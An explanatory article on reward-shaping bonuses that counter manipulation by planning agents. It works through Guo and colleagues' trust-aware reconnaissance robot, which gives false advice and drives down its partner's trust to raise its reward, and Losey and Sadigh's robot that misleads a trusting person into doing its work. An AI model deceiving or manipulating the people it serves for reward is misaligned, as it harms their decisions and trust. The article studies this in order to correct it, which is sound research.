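# Reward-shaping bonuses against manipulation: correcting how an agent treats people without losing its main objective

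## What is a reward-shaping bonus, and what counts as manipulating a person's state?

A reward-shaping bonus is an extra term that a designer adds to the numerical score an artificial agent tries to maximise. The original score, called the task reward, represents the agent's main objective, such as finishing a search quickly and safely. The bonus rewards something else, or penalises it if the sign is negative, and so changes how the agent goes about the task. Such bonuses come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent finds good behaviour by maximising reward over time.

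An agent that plans ahead may score best by changing what the person it works with trusts, believes or wants. One use of a reward-shaping bonus is to remove that advantage while keeping the task as the main objective. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed such a bonus for a robot that models human trust. The bonus's weight shrinks as the mission goes on.

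### A robot that gives advice

A simplified version of a mission simulated by Guo and colleagues can introduce the basic terms. A robot and a person search buildings together. The robot enters each building first, scans it for danger, and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person then decides whether to wear it.

Each building is one round. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The robot's *actions* are its two possible recommendations. After each round it receives a *reward*, such as 1 point if the person made the right choice about the gear and 0 if not. The *horizon* is the number of rounds left. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and horizon, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that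 the current state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that over N rounds the quantity to maximise is

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N],

where r₁ is the reward in the first round and E is the average over chance. An *optimal policy* is one that makes J as large as possible, and there may be more than one. A planner can find it by working backwards. In the final round it picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the round before, it picks the action with the highest sum of two things: the expected reward now, and γ times the best total available from the state to which the action leads. The person enters the calculation through the second part of that sum.

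### Trust as one more variable

Advice helps only if the person takes it, which depends on trust. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A robot that left trust out of its model would predict people's behavior poorly, so researchers include trust in the state. The robot has to estimate trust because it cannot observe it directly, but this complicates the computation more than the logic.

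Once trust is part of the state, the robot's actions change it. Trust rises when the robot's advice turns out right and falls when it turns out wrong. The planner treats trust like any other state variable, such as the position of a door, because nothing in the mathematics marks it as belonging to a person.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite. Trust starts at 0.52, rises by 0.10 after right advice and falls by 0.20 after wrong advice, since failures tend to lower trust more than successes raise it. The robot's scan is always correct, and γ is 0.9.

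With one round left, honest advice earns 0.52 on average and wrong advice earns 0.48, so the robot should be honest. With two rounds left the sums come out differently:

| Advice in round one | Expected reward, round one | Trust afterwards | Best expected reward, round two | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 (honest again) | 1.078 |
| Wrong | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 (wrong again) | 1.092 |

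The lie reduces the robot's reward by 0.04 in the first round and increases it by 0.054 in the second, because a person who reliably does the opposite is easier to steer than one who is wavering. The dishonesty arose from a longer horizon and a person whose state the robot could shift, even though nobody wrote it into the reward.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the example, the path runs from advice to trust to the person's next decision. With one round left, there is no next decision, so the agent has no incentive to control trust. The paper makes the same point about recommender systems, which cannot make anyone addicted in a single step but might over many. It also cautions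 that a system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive, but this is little reassurance with the robot above, which computes its best policy exactly.

### Where influence becomes manipulation

A good adviser also changes people's beliefs, and a good robot should earn their trust. If every change in a person's state counted as manipulation, a robot would be acceptable only if it had no influence on anyone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises. The system is meant to change what the student believes, and the student may have asked for that.

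In the robot's situation, manipulation can be defined as changing or exploiting the human state because doing so raises the agent's reward, and in a way the person would not endorse. The human state is the person's trust, beliefs, preferences, or anything else about them that the agent can change and that affects its reward. The definition includes "exploiting" because, in the second round in the table, the robot lies again to make use of distrust that already exists. Guo and colleagues use "manipulation", mostly in quotation marks, both for driving trust down and for giving reversed advice to someone whose trust is already low.

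Much of the literature would draw the line somewhere else. Carroll and colleagues sort the disagreement along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

*Intent.* Some philosophers hold that a manipulator must mean to manipulate, which is hard to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues use a looser condition, under which a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, sets a weaker condition: an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. A fraudster who will use whatever works meets this condition, as does a recommender that picks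 whatever holds attention. The condition describes a reward maximiser rather well, and it is why the definition above includes the word "because". Intent is easy to establish for the advising robot, since its model of the person and its reward are both written down and anyone can check that it chose the lie for its effect on trust. Nobody can yet read either one from a large language model with confidence.

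Several recent definitions of manipulation are based on *covertness*. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts often define it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way, calling influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if they know about it but do not accept it. Klenk gives good counterexamples of manipulation that people can notice. House buyers may know why a viewing smells of fresh cookies, and customers stuck in a subscription that is tedious to cancel usually see what is going on. Klenk adds that a covertness test shifts the burden onto victims, who are then expected to get better at noticing. Covertness is also hard to measure,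 because people often misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them nudges them toward saying yes.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, so it always involves harm in the process, but it causes harm in the outcome only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act focuses more on outcomes, forbidding subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

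In the toy robot example, a manipulative process does not produce a worse outcome. Over two rounds, the lying robot leads the person to the right choice 1.16 times on average, compared with 1.14 for the honest one. Someone who counted only injuries and lost time would find nothing to correct. Any objection must therefore be to the process or to consequences outside the model. Guo and colleagues raise one such consequence when they warn that people may eventually stop using such a robot. Process and outcome can also differ in practice. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a language model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

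Any outcome test also needs a baseline for judging whether the person is worse off. The person's starting point is a poor choice, since people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that this hides a value judgement, because someone must decide what "without the system" means and whether a natural change, such as a drift into more polarised views, is acceptable just because it is natural.

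*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines manipulation by a statement's effect on people's choices, without requiring intent or covertness. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that they have seen all the publicly available relevant information and had adequate time to think. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the person reasons well, so nobody has to decide what a perfectly rational person would want, and experimenters could at least approximate the conditions.

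Other recent work draws a similar line according to whose interests the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, bases this on whether the steering mainly serves the system or its designer instead of the user's "reflective interests". It does not treat manipulation as always unethical. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent gives the same prompt to stand up and the user responds in the same way. The prompt is help if the user's vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploitation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

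Endorsement is probably the best of these tests for separating the mathematics tutor from the lying robot, but the result depends on what people are asked to endorse. Tarsney's version applies to choices, and judged by choices alone, the robot's second lie does well because, at a trust of 0.32, lying leads the person to the right decision 68% of the time and honesty only 32%. A well-informed person would more plausibly reject the low trust itself and the deliberate errors that produced it. The definition above therefore covers the human state as well as the resulting decision.

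The test would also take thousands of hours of human work for a single language model, by Tarsney's estimate. Carroll and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking people in advance what influence they want, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Their later approval is weak evidence if the influence also shaped it. An agent cannot consult the person's considered judgement at every step, so a designer who wants a bonus against manipulation has to reward something measurable, such as a rise in trust, and hope that it correlates with what people would endorse.

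### Train on one reward, judge by another

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes shaping as training the agent on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the bonus, while still evaluating its performance by R alone. Shaping differs from replacing the reward because R remains the measure of performance.

In the example, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for right advice in round one and nothing in round two. Honesty is now worth 1.128 and lying 1.092, so the robot's best policy is to tell the truth in both rounds. Under R alone, without the bonus, the honest policy is worth 1.078 and the lying one 1.092. The difference of 0.014, a little over 1%, is the *performance loss*, which is the task reward the agent gives up by following the shaped reward. The 0.05 is the bonus's *weight*, and its drop to zero in round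 two is a very abrupt *decay schedule*.

Reward shaping takes its name and idea from animal training, and researchers did not invent it to prevent manipulation. The reference entry *Reward Shaping* defines it as supplying extra rewards "to make a problem easier to learn". When a learner is rewarded only at the end of a long task, dozens of decisions may separate a good move from its reward, so the learner gets little guidance along the way. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explained that shaping helps by cutting the number of decisions a learner has to make before it gets accurate feedback. For a simple algorithm of their own, they proved that the experience needed grows exponentially with that number but does not depend on the total number of states. Early uses included training a small mobile robot and teaching a simulated rider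 to steer a bicycle toward a goal.

When a bonus is meant only to speed up learning, any lasting effect on behaviour is a defect. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, warned that arbitrary bonuses can lead a learner to settle on a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward but not for the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Wiewiora showed that, for common learning algorithms, a bonus of this form has the same effect as starting the learner with better guesses.

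Correcting manipulation is a different use of shaping from speeding up learning. Laud and DeJong hinted at it in their previous paper, *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002), where they described shaping as a positive or negative increment that encourages or discourages behaviours, although the behaviour in question was walking on two legs in a simulator. Guo and colleagues computed the trust-modelling robot's optimal policy directly, by a backward calculation like the one above, so there was no slow learning to accelerate, and the bonus could only be useful by changing which policy came out best. In their 2023 paper, they acknowledge that shaping began as a way to speed up learning, and they accept a limited performance loss in order to build trust. The guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved is helpful for faster learning but a problem here, because if lying is the only optimal policy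 for the task reward, a bonus that preserves the optimal policy will leave the robot lying.

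## Why would an agent that cares only about its task manipulate the person it works with?

The robot in the two-round example lied for a gain of just over 1%. In the full mission that Guo and colleagues simulated, a single piece of false advice can be worth much more to the team. The robot has a reason to mislead its human partner, even though they share a goal and the robot has better information, because of an assumption about what people do when they distrust an adviser.

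### The mission and its scores

The team searches 15 sites in a town. Each site has its own probability of containing a threat, and the team starts with a rough intelligence estimate of it. At each site, the robot scans for a more accurate estimate, then advises the person whether to wear protective gear. The gear prevents nearly all injury, but it is slow to put on.

The task reward counts lost health and spent time as costs. Guo and colleagues gave health a weight of 1 and time a weight of 0.2, which leads to four possible scores per site:

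| Situation | Health lost | Time spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, gear | 1 | 300 | −61 |
| Threat, no gear | 100 | 50 | −110 |
| No threat, gear | 0 | 250 | −50 |
| No threat, no gear | 0 | 30 | −6 |

If p is the probability of a threat, wearing the gear is worth −50 − 11p on average, and going without it is worth −6 − 104p. These are equal when p is about 0.47, so honest advice is to wear the gear when the scan shows a higher probability and to go without it otherwise.

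The robot tracks trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). A recommendation that matches what the site turns out to contain adds 10 to α, and one that does not adds 20 to β. (The 2021 paper's update equation has its success and failure labels swapped. Guo and colleagues printed it correctly in 2023.)

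Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so trust is 0.67. One correct recommendation raises it to 0.69, and one wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.59. Each new experience changes trust less as α and β grow. Experiments with people support the general direction of these changes. In a table-clearing task, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that trust, measured by a questionnaire, gradually rose when people watched the robot succeed and fell when they watched it fail.

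The trust update depends only on the recommendation, regardless of whether the person followed it. Someone who ignores a false warning and leaves quickly and unharmed has still had a bad experience with the robot, and trusts it less at the next site.

### Two models of a distrustful person

Guo and colleagues compared two models of how trust affects behaviour. In both, the person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. The models differ in what the person does the rest of the time.

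Under the *reverse-psychology model*, the person does the opposite of what the robot advised. Under the *disuse model*, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgement. The simulation represents that judgement by having them wear the gear with a probability equal to the intelligence estimate, so if the estimate is 20%, they wear it 20% of the time. This is crude, since under the mission's scoring nobody should wear the gear at 20%. But it does capture the important feature of disuse, which is that the robot's advice has no effect.

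### One site where false advice pays

Suppose the robot's scan shows a 6% chance of a threat. Wearing the gear is worth −50.66 on average and going without it is worth −12.24, so going without is better by 38.42 points. The person's trust is 0.3, and for the disuse model let the intelligence estimate be 20%. The expected scores are:

| Robot's advice | Reverse-psychology model | Disuse model |
|---|---|---|
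| Honest: "no gear" | −39.13 | −17.62 |
| False: "wear the gear" | −23.77 | −29.14 |

When the robot honestly advises a reverse-psychology person to go in without the gear, they do so 30% of the time. If the robot lies and recommends the gear, they go in without it 70% of the time, and the expected score rises by about 15.4 points. Under the disuse model, the same lie lowers the team's score by about 11.5 points.

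If trust is t and the gap between the better and worse choices is Δ, false advice at a single site gains (1 − 2t)Δ under the reverse-psychology model, which is positive whenever t is below 0.5. Under the disuse model, false advice loses tΔ, so it never helps, and at zero trust the robot's recommendation makes no difference.

This explains why the robot would exploit existing distrust, but explaining why it would create more requires looking at several sites together.

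### Why the robot would lower trust

To study longer missions, Guo and colleagues computed the robot's best recommendation at each site for many combinations of α and β. Under the reverse-psychology model, the results divide along the line where α equals β, which makes trust 0.5. The best recommendation is honest on one side of this line and flips on the other.

Each combination also has a value, which is the reward the robot can expect from there to the end of the mission. The computed values are almost symmetric about the same line. The robot can expect about as much reward when trust is low as when it is high, because it can steer someone who does the opposite 80% of the time just as well as someone who complies 80% of the time.

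Low trust is also much easier to reach than high trust. A person who starts with α at 50 and β at 100 has a trust of 0.33. Five wrong recommendations bring their trust down to 0.2, at which point they do the opposite 80% of the time. Getting them to comply 80% of the time would take 35 correct recommendations, and the mission has only 15 sites. Even reaching neutral trust would take five correct recommendations, and each would lose the team points because the person would still be more likely than not to do the opposite. So the robot keeps giving false advice, which lowers trust further and makes later false advice earn more points on average.

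Near the neutral line, the robot has a reason to push trust down even though it is not yet low. Suppose α and β are both 75. A correct recommendation moves trust to 0.53 and a wrong one moves it to 0.44, almost twice as far from 0.5. At exactly 0.5, lying does not lower the robot's immediate expected reward, because the person is equally likely to do either thing whatever the robot advises. If this site and the next both have a 6% chance of a threat, lying now earns the robot about 0.8 points more at the next site than telling the truth would, after discounting and allowing for the chance that the false warning comes true. The robot will therefore lie to some people whose trust is slightly above 0.5. In the simulation, this moved the dividing line slightly into the trusting region at every site except the last, where there is no later decision to influence.

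Guo and colleagues then simulated 10,000 whole missions for each setting. With an accurate scanner and a person who actually followed the reverse-psychology model, teams that began with a trust of 0.67 scored −798 on average. Teams that began at 0.33 scored −768 and finished with trust at 0.22. Distrust slightly improved the team's performance, at least by the measure the robot was maximising. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a later simulation with a card game, also found that a robot planning for team benefit often used reverse psychology.

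Under the disuse model, the robot gave honest advice and did not manipulate. It valued high trust more than low trust because it treated its own scan as the truth and so expected better results from a person who followed its advice. But when Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the intelligence report as the truth instead, low trust became more valuable, since the robot now did better if the person ignored it. The disuse model therefore removes the gain from reversed advice at a single site, but an agent that thinks its partner knows better could still have some reason to lose their trust.

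A robot does worse when it has the wrong model of the person, whichever way it is wrong. When trust began at 0.33 and the person practised disuse, a robot that assumed reverse psychology scored −809 on average, compared with −711 for one that assumed disuse, and trust ended at 0.22 instead of 0.48. The first robot had lied to someone who was not reversing its advice, which hurt both the mission and the relationship. When the person did reverse the advice, wrongly assuming disuse lowered the score even more, from −768 to −878.

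### Do people do the opposite of advice they distrust?

Guo and colleagues cite *Do People Use Reverse Psychology?* by MacDonald, Nail and Harper (2011), a paper on how often people use reverse psychology on others, as psychological support for the reverse-psychology model. According to Simply Psychology's *Reverse Psychology*, 105 of the paper's 159 participants could describe a real occasion when they had argued for the opposite of what they wanted, and on average they reported doing so more than once a month. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, describe a second study from the same paper in which 26 of 69 students gave valid examples.

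Like the robot, these participants were the ones giving the reversed advice. The study relies on their own reports, so it is decent evidence that people think the tactic works but weak evidence that their targets did the opposite of what they were told. According to Simply Psychology, no published experiment has tested the tactic directly by randomly assigning people to hear either a reversed demand or a plain request.

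Psychologists recognise the behaviour that the model requires and call it *anticonformity*, which Nail and colleagues define as purposefully doing the opposite of what someone suggests. One common explanation is *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be threatening. But anticonformity may be rare in some settings. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give wrong answers. Nail and colleagues report that only one of the 984 responses that could have moved away from the majority's position did so, and even that one may have been a mistake. Those participants were under social pressure from a group, though, which is quite different from getting advice from an unreliable machine.

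Nail and colleagues also discuss a racetrack betting experiment in which people with a strong need to avoid influence tended to reject useful tips from credible experts, even after losing their previous bet. They take this as a sign that such people are disposed toward anticonformity. The result fits disuse at least as well, since the participants could have relied on their own judgement, and in a race with several horses, no single bet is the opposite of a tip.

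Another problem is that trust alone determines whether the simulated person does the opposite of what the robot suggests. According to Simply Psychology, reactance depends on a felt loss of choice, and distrust of the sender does not reliably produce the same pushback. A trusted robot that gives orders could therefore provoke more defiance than a polite one that is often wrong.

There is a better argument for the model than reactance. With only two options, an adviser that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right, because a person can do the opposite of what it recommends. This would justify reversing the advice of a robot that was wrong more than half the time. But the trust model counts each failure twice as heavily as each success, so over a long run a robot that is right 60% of the time ends up with a trust of about 0.43. The simulated person then does the opposite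 of its advice more often than not, even though they would make better decisions by always following it.

Research on AI advice mostly suggests that people underuse it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), one treatment made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that they replaced recommendations they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. The paper interprets this as people preferring their own inferior judgement.

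*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) looked for reactance more directly. Experts who always received AI advice became less willing to accept it over time. Acceptance fell further among those whom the AI had contradicted less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the experts were reacting to the annoyance of being contradicted.

### What the Michigan studies add

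Researchers at the University of Michigan, where Guo, Shi and Yang did the original work, later ran similar missions with human participants. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses. A drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle, which was safer but slower. After each house, the participants rated their trust in the drone's recommendations.

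The trust model predicted these ratings fairly well, with a typical error of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people fell into three types: "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), the source of the trust model, had already found these types in another task.

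The choice between reverse psychology and disuse matters most for disbelievers. The 2022 study could not settle that choice, because the drone planned its advice assuming that people follow the reverse-psychology model, and the analysis focused on how trust changed. Bhat and colleagues concluded that future work should consider other models of behaviour.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) came closer to observing what distrustful people do. Its 130 participants searched drone photographs for threats with help from an automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time, while also keeping a drifting circle on target on another screen. They could follow the detector blindly or take time away from the circle to check the photographs themselves. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow it blindly. This fits disuse, but it also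 shows that people can check the advice before deciding, an option that neither model includes.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 people each completed three 40-site missions, using a different version of the robot for each mission. Two versions kept their own priorities between safety and speed instead of adapting to the person's. Average trust in these two was low, at 0.42 and 0.45. If people had followed the robot with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise done the opposite, they would have taken its advice at about 17 or 18 sites. They actually took it at 28.2 and 28.7 sites on average. The disuse model can reproduce these figures if people's own judgement agreed with the robot about half the time.

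This comparison treats a rating on a trust slider as a probability, which it may not be. With the version that did adapt, people reported an average trust of 0.65 but took the advice at almost 36 of the 40 sites, so the ratings may understate how willing people are to follow a robot in general. Averages can also hide a few people who do the opposite of what they are advised. Even so, the gap between 17 and 28 is large enough to make reverse psychology a poor default assumption for this kind of mission.

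The group's own models have moved in the same direction. Bhat, Shi and colleagues used a "bounded rationality disuse" model, and Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) used it again in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. In this model, a person who rejects the advice chooses for themselves and is more likely to pick the option with the higher expected reward. A parameter sets how often they do so, from half the time to nearly always.

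Other tasks may need an even richer model. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, found that acceptance or rejection alone did not describe the influence of AI advice well. The effects depended on what the system recommended and how people turned the recommendation into a decision. Most advice leaves room for this variation, unlike a choice between gear and no gear.

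### Exploiting people who do trust the robot

The manipulation that Guo and colleagues found may be uncommon in practice if few people reverse the advice they receive. But the incentive to manipulate people is more general. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, showed that a robot can also benefit from a person's trust.

In the main example, a robot and a person are setting a table. Both want as many plates on it as possible, but each would prefer the other to carry them. The person does not know how hard the robot finds carrying plates, and judges this by watching it. A trusting person assumes that the robot is not acting to create an impression, so if it brings only one plate, the person concludes that carrying is hard for it.

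The robot and the person play two rounds, and each can carry up to two plates per round. Each one's final score is the number of plates on the table minus a penalty for their own effort. If the person knows the robot's true penalty for carrying, the robot brings two plates in each round and the person brings none. The robot scores 2.4 and the person scores 4. With a trusting person, the robot does better by bringing one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person concludes that the robot's penalty for carrying is high and brings two plates themselves. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

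Losey and Sadigh also considered a person who reasons fully about what the robot might be doing. When this person was confident that the robot found carrying easy, the robot could not fool them and carried all four plates. The trusting person started with the same beliefs but lost out because they took the robot's behaviour at face value.

Misleading someone did not always leave them worse off. In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which persuaded the person that the robot had little interest in the goal and that they should take over. The total cost for both of them was lower than when the robot pushed toward the goal from the start.

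Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start of each trial to get the person more involved. People put in more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. When asked whether the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright, they rated the second robot 3.45 out of 7 on average and the helpful one 5.60, although both had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

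The study was small, and the researchers had scripted the unbalancing strategy, so only the simulations show a planner arriving at misleading behaviour on its own. The volunteers' results are evidence that such behaviour can mislead real people without their noticing.

In the reconnaissance mission, the robot and the person have the same goal, and the robot lies because it expects the person to do the opposite of what it recommends. In the plate example, their interests partly conflict, and the robot needs the person to believe what its actions suggest. Both robots manipulate because they can change what the person believes and earn more reward by doing so. The bonus for gaining trust that Guo and colleagues proposed addresses the reconnaissance robot's incentive to be distrusted, but it gives the plate-carrying robot no reason to stop manipulating.

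## What bonus was proposed, and did it work?

The reconnaissance robot lowers its partner's trust because nothing in its task reward depends on keeping that trust. Guo and colleagues therefore added a term for gaining it. At site k, the robot plans with the reward

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) · 1(A_k).

R_m is the task reward, and A_k is the event that the robot's action raises the person's trust. 1(A_k) equals 1 if that event happens and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) is always positive but shrinks as k grows, so trust has the most influence at the early sites and the task reward dominates later. Guo and colleagues kept the task reward because earlier experiments had suggested that a robot that only maximises trust may not help the team.

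In the simulation, Guo and colleagues awarded the bonus whenever the recommendation matched what the site contained. Their trust model makes such a match equivalent to a gain in trust, but with a real person it would only be a proxy for one.

This bonus rewards the robot when its advice turns out to match the site, but good advice doesn't always match. If injuries were penalized much more heavily than they are in this mission, recommending the gear would be sensible even at a site with a 20% chance of a threat. That advice would fail to match the site, and lose the bonus, four times out of five. Under the mission's actual scores, the best advice differs from the advice most likely to match only when the chance of a threat is between about 47% and 50%.

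### How the bonus breaks the feedback loop

The bonus makes a trusting person more valuable to the robot than an equally predictable distrustful one. Take again a site with a 6% chance of a threat, a person who follows the reverse-psychology model, and an illustrative weight of 10 points:

| Person's trust | Robot's advice | Expected task reward | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Honest: "no gear" | −19.92 | 9.4 | −10.52 |
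| 0.8 | False: "wear the gear" | −42.98 | 0.6 | −42.38 |
| 0.2 | Honest: "no gear" | −42.98 | 9.4 | −33.58 |
| 0.2 | False: "wear the gear" | −19.92 | 0.6 | −19.32 |

On task reward alone, the robot's best result is −19.92 with either person. With the bonus, its best result is 8.8 points higher with the trusting person than with the distrustful one, because honest advice to the trusting person earns both the task reward and the bonus. With the distrustful person, the robot has to sacrifice one to get the other.

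When trust is near neutral, the bonus reverses the robot's preference for lowering it, because high trust is worth more and the honest advice that builds it earns an immediate bonus. Guo and colleagues found that when several sites remained, the robot gave honest advice at most trust levels, including some slightly below neutral.

The table also shows where the bonus fails. At a trust of 0.2, the false advice still wins. Using the earlier notation, with t for trust, p for the probability of a threat and Δ for the gap between the better and worse choices, honesty wins at a single site with p below 0.47 only if

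λ(1 − 2p) > (1 − 2t)Δ.

For a 6% threat and a trust of 0.3, λ must exceed about 17.5 points. The weight in the simulation starts at around 30 but falls below 0.05 by the fifteenth site, so at the end the robot still lies to almost anyone whose trust is below 0.5. Guo and colleagues report this result and explain that the robot concentrates on the mission because so little interaction is left. They conclude that the bonus can keep the robot from actively pursuing low trust. It does not stop the robot from exploiting existing low trust, which also counts as manipulation under the definition used here.

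### What happened over whole missions

The 10,000-mission simulations also included robots with the bonus. Guo and colleagues judged every mission by its task reward alone. In the table below, the "poor" scanner is no more accurate than the team's existing intelligence report. The first two columns of scores are for a robot that assumes reverse psychology, and the last is for a robot that assumes disuse and has no bonus.

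| Starting trust | Scanner | When not complying, the person | No bonus | With bonus | Assumes disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Poor | does the opposite | −816 | −818 | −819 |
| 0.67 | Good | does the opposite | −798 | −801 | −801 |
| 0.67 | Poor | ignores the robot | −744 | −725 | −723 |
| 0.67 | Good | ignores the robot | −716 | −698 | −700 |
| 0.33 | Poor | does the opposite | −791 | −842 | −876 |
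| 0.33 | Good | does the opposite | −768 | −833 | −878 |
| 0.33 | Poor | ignores the robot | −803 | −762 | −727 |
| 0.33 | Good | ignores the robot | −809 | −763 | −711 |

Final trust is the same for both kinds of person, since only the accuracy of the recommendations affects it:

| Starting trust | Scanner | No bonus | With bonus | Assumes disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Poor | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
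| 0.67 | Good | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Poor | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.33 | Good | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The bonus worked well when the person started out trusting the robot. Even with a person who really did the opposite, the robot lost only 2 or 3 points by using the bonus, which is close to the simulation's sampling error. Final trust rose to the level reached by the robot that assumes disuse, which always advises honestly. Without the bonus, a run of bad luck could lead the robot to lie, since three wrong recommendations in a row lower trust from 0.67 to 0.48. The bonus seems to have prevented this.

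When the person started out distrustful, the results were more mixed. If they really did the opposite of what the robot advised, the bonus lowered the average score by 51 points (about 6%) with the poor scanner and 65 points (about 8%) with the good one, but trust ended at 0.35, compared with 0.24 or 0.22 without the bonus. Trust had started at 0.33, so the bonus mostly stopped it from falling and did little to build it.

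The trust model gives a rough estimate of how honest the robot was. With the good scanner, a final trust of 0.22 corresponds to about 4 correct recommendations out of 15, a final trust of 0.35 to about 8, and the honest robot's 0.48 to about 11. An honest robot is sometimes wrong because some sites are close to a coin toss. By this estimate, the robot with the bonus still gave false advice at six or seven sites in an average mission.

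A likely reason is that the bonus can fade before trust has risen enough to keep the robot honest. Honest advice raises trust, and with higher trust the robot gives up less reward by being honest, but the weight on the bonus keeps shrinking. If the first few recommendations turn out right, trust gets close to neutral before the bonus fades, and the robot then gives up little by staying honest. If a couple turn out wrong, the robot goes back to lying. The spread of the results fits this explanation. With the good scanner, final trust had a standard deviation of 0.12 with the bonus, compared with 0.05 for the robot without it and 0.07 for the honest robot.

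### Insurance against the wrong model

The bonus raised the team's score when the robot was wrong about the person. With a distrustful person who in fact ignored the robot, the score improved from −803 to −762 with the poor scanner and from −809 to −763 with the good one. The robot's false advice never helped this person, so the team gained whenever the bonus discouraged it. At the higher starting trust, the gain was 18 or 19 points, enough for the robot to do about as well as one with the right model of the person.

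The bonus therefore loses the designer some points if people really do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, and wins some back if they do not. It corrects only one kind of mistake. A robot that wrongly assumes disuse already gives honest advice, so the bonus has nothing to correct, and the robot's scores with a distrustful reverse-psychology person stayed within 2 points of −876 and −878.

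A correct model of the person works better than the bonus. When a distrustful person ignored the robot, a robot that correctly assumed this behavior, called disuse, scored −727 and −711 without a bonus. For a robot with the wrong assumption, the bonus recovered only about half of the lost score.

The table also shows how the bonus performs when the designer does not know which kind of person the robot will meet. With a good scanner and trust starting at 0.33, the best average score comes from assuming reverse psychology without a bonus if the person is less than 53% likely to be someone who ignores the robot. Above 53%, it comes from assuming disuse. The robot with the bonus never has the best average, but it falls at most 65 points short of the best, compared with 98 for the same robot without the bonus and 110 for the robot that assumes disuse. A designer who cares only about the average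 mission score has little reason to add the bonus, but one who also objects to the lying might want it.

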